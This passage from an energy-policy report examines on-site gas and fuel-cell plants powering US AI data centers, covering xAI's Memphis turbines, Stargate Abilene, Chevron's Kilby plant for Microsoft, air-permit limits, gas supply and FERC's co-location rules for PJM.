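SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power more than half of new US data centers from 2028. SemiAnalysis sells data on this industry to investors and suppliers, and some of the orders have no site yet. Still, binding orders are much better evidence than announcements.

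#### What EIA's figures leave out

EIA's inventory doesn't include islanded plants, which have no grid connection. The instructions for its generator survey limit the survey to plants that are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A temporary plant at a grid-connected site should therefore appear in the inventory.

The official figures therefore understate how much capacity the country is adding. Cleanview's figures imply that about 3 GW of on-site capacity opened between June and November, almost half of the 6.3 GW of gas that developers told EIA they would add in all of 2026. Some of that 3 GW is at grid-connected sites, so the official figures omit less than the full amount. Electricity sales also exclude the power that islanded data centers consume, so the tests of grid supply against grid load remain valid, but they miss part of AI's growth.

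### Three sites

#### xAI in Memphis

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 2024 with rented gas turbines and engines mounted on trucks. The grid connection came later.

xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 on 7 March 2025 and installed about 200 MW of cooling by 22 August, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build a similar amount.

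The power plant for Colossus 2 is across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By June, the two Memphis sites had 1,498 MW of turbines running, about three-quarters of the on-site capacity that Thomas found operating nationwide. Satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

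#### Stargate in Abilene

The Abilene campus has ten gas turbines totaling 360 MW, five of them derived from aircraft engines. They could supply at most 30 percent of its expected peak demand of 1.2 GW, so the campus depends mainly on the local utility, AEP Texas. Crusoe, which is building the campus, used the turbines to start before full grid service was available. Pandey and colleagues expect the turbines to become backup generators afterward, which would save the cost of buying diesel backups.

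#### Chevron's plant for Microsoft

In 2026, Microsoft signed a deal with the oil company Chevron for 2.7 GW of on-site capacity. The plant, called Kilby, is planned for West Texas, and its air permit was still pending in early December. State environmental commissioners are due to vote on requests for a hearing about it on 16 December, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

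Kilby is more than seven times the size of the Abilene plant and bigger than everything Cleanview found operating nationwide in June. Its progress will show better than xAI's rented turbines did whether developers can build on-site power at this scale.

### What limits on-site plants

#### Equipment

Planned increases in engine production weaken the claim that the country can't raise its power supply quickly. Large turbines come mainly from three companies, but Holbrook and colleagues count 22 makers with sizable orders for data center power, up from 12 a year earlier. The Austrian engine maker INNIO expects to raise its yearly output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030. Caterpillar plans to make nearly three times as many large engines as in 2024. Engines run cooler than turbines and use mostly ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, so their makers depend less on the scarce castings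 that limit turbine production.

Engine makers also sell engines for ships, factories and other countries' grids, so US data centers won't get all of their output. On-site plants need transformers and switchgear, as the grid does. Installing the engines also takes electricians, who are already scarce and are needed for the data center itself.

Running AI chips from a small plant is also harder than running them from the grid. At Colossus 1, power use jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the swings.

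Bloom Energy, the main maker of fuel cells, claims its systems need no extra equipment to handle such swings. But Holbrook and colleagues found that Bloom typically supplies about 2 MW of supercapacitors, which store power for very short bursts, for every 3 MW of fuel cells. At that ratio, a planned 2.45 GW plant in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW. Bloom's surveys of data center developers about their plans for on-site power also deserve caution, because Bloom profits if customers believe that everyone else is leaving the grid.

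#### Air permits

Regulators judge a gas plant by its potential to emit, the pollution it would release if it ran at full power all year. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any one regulated pollutant generally needs a full federal review, with air-quality modeling and public comment. The law gives regulators a year to decide once the application is complete. The threshold for review is lower where the air is already bad, at 100 tons of nitrogen oxides in Northern Virginia and 25 in Dallas and Houston.

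With good pollution controls, a 250 MW gas plant emits about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues. A 1 GW plant would emit about 965 tons, far over the limit that triggers a full review. Developers have tried to avoid that review by splitting plants up, promising to run them less or choosing a more lenient state.

Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows how on-site power can be delayed. In November 2025 its developers applied for two separate gas plants, each with emissions just under the 250-ton limit. One could have emitted 521 tons, but the developers offered to cap it at 248.9. The state thought a cap so close to the limit would be unenforceable. The developers lowered it to 245 tons, and the public then submitted about 7,000 comments. In April 2026 the developers withdrew both applications and switched to Bloom fuel cells,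 which would emit about 37 tons. But in August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding. The project's pipeline is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect full power until mid-2028.

Fuel cells can get permits quickly elsewhere. Texas approved a 560 MW fuel cell plant in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. Because the permit cost so little, it is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant.

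Lawsuits are a risk even for plants already running. Opponents have gone to federal court to challenge Mississippi's permit exemption for xAI's turbines. A January 2026 federal rule confirmed that turbines of this size must meet emission standards even if they are portable, so other developers may not be able to copy xAI's approach.

Texas has issued the most permits. After its two-month permit freeze ended in November, the state quickly approved about 5 GW more, bringing the total to around 26 GW. One permit allows 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW at OpenAI's Shackelford campus. Governor-elect Hinojosa, who wants to pause new permits, has said she can't stop data centers that already have them.

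#### Gas

Gas contracts help show whether a developer will use all the capacity it seeks a permit for. The developer of the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas is seeking a permit for 5,230 MW of engines but has contracted for enough gas to run only about 750 MW. It may sign further contracts, or it may have asked for a much larger permit than it needs.

The Hubbard contract implies that 1 GW of engines burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day. If all 26 GW with permits in Texas ran at full power, they would burn about 5 billion cubic feet a day, a seventh of what all US power plants use. Texas produces enough gas for this, but each site still needs a pipeline with spare capacity. Developers there can build their own short pipelines with only state approval for the route, which is one reason so many choose Texas.

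### FERC's rules for data centers beside power plants

FERC calls a data center "co-located" if it connects on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's rules for such sites were so unclear that utilities treated the sites differently, and that some sites might use the grid without paying for it. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) directed PJM to require one of three transmission services for co-located data centers.

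| Service | What the data center gets | Which site it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Firm supply for its whole load, with non-firm supply until upgrades are finished | One with a temporary plant |
| Firm contract demand | Firm supply up to a chosen amount, for at least a year | One that needs limited but assured backup |
| Non-firm contract demand | Supply up to a chosen amount when the lines have room | One that can do without the grid at busy times |

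In PJM, a data center that never draws from the grid can choose non-firm service at 0 MW. It still has to pay, based on its total demand, for keeping the grid's frequency steady and for plants that can restart the grid after a blackout. If nobody takes any of these services for the data center, the on-site power plant has to disconnect from PJM and supply it off the grid, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025).

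PJM then tried to narrow the new services. It wanted each data center to reserve enough service to cover its whole demand, and it wanted to offer non-firm service only when the neighboring plant was out. PJM argued that it hadn't planned its lines for these loads and that regular use would leave less margin for emergencies.

FERC rejected both limits in its June 2026 *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*. The commission wrote that data centers must be able to request non-firm service every day, because PJM can refuse it whenever the lines are full. It also opened the new services to other sites with on-site generation if they can limit their use of the grid.

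PJM's market monitor objected that the system would become unmanageable if most data centers chose non-firm service. FERC replied that non-firm customers accept frequent cuts as part of the service. That is reasonable as long as data centers actually stop drawing power when told to, so the penalties for ignoring instructions are important. PJM will end service to a customer that twice ignores an instruction to cut demand (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part*).

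Commissioner Judy Chang supported the order but worried that co-located sites might pay too little toward the grid and leave other customers with the cost, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). FERC put off deciding on an extra charge until it sees how data centers use the services.

PJM first proposed to start the services in June 2029. After FERC asked it to justify the delay, PJM requested a start date of 16 March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA. If FERC agrees, the services will be available during the years when new gas turbines are scarcest.

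The rules can reduce the lines and grid capacity a data center needs, but they don't create power plants. A data center can get power quickly from an adjacent plant, as Wilson and colleagues note, but only if the plant already exists. A new plant adds supply but has to go through the queue to sell power to the grid.

### When on-site plants join the grid

Developers will eventually want a grid connection for many sites that start on their own power, because plants shared through the grid are usually cheaper and more reliable. Some developers plan for 99 or 99.9 percent availability while off the grid and expect a grid connection to prevent about nine-tenths of the remaining outages.

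If 10 GW of these sites asked for firm service in 2030 and moved their generators elsewhere, they would use up a full year of new grid capacity, by the low end of the 2026 estimate. If they kept their generators and ran them whenever the grid was short, they would add almost nothing to peak demand. They could do this more easily than most data centers because their generators would already have full air permits.

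Whether owners keep their generators on site will depend partly on what they can earn by moving them. As long as new turbines take years to arrive, a used one that can start running at another campus within months is worth much more than a backup generator that runs a few days a year. Utilities could offer earlier connections on the condition that owners keep their generators.
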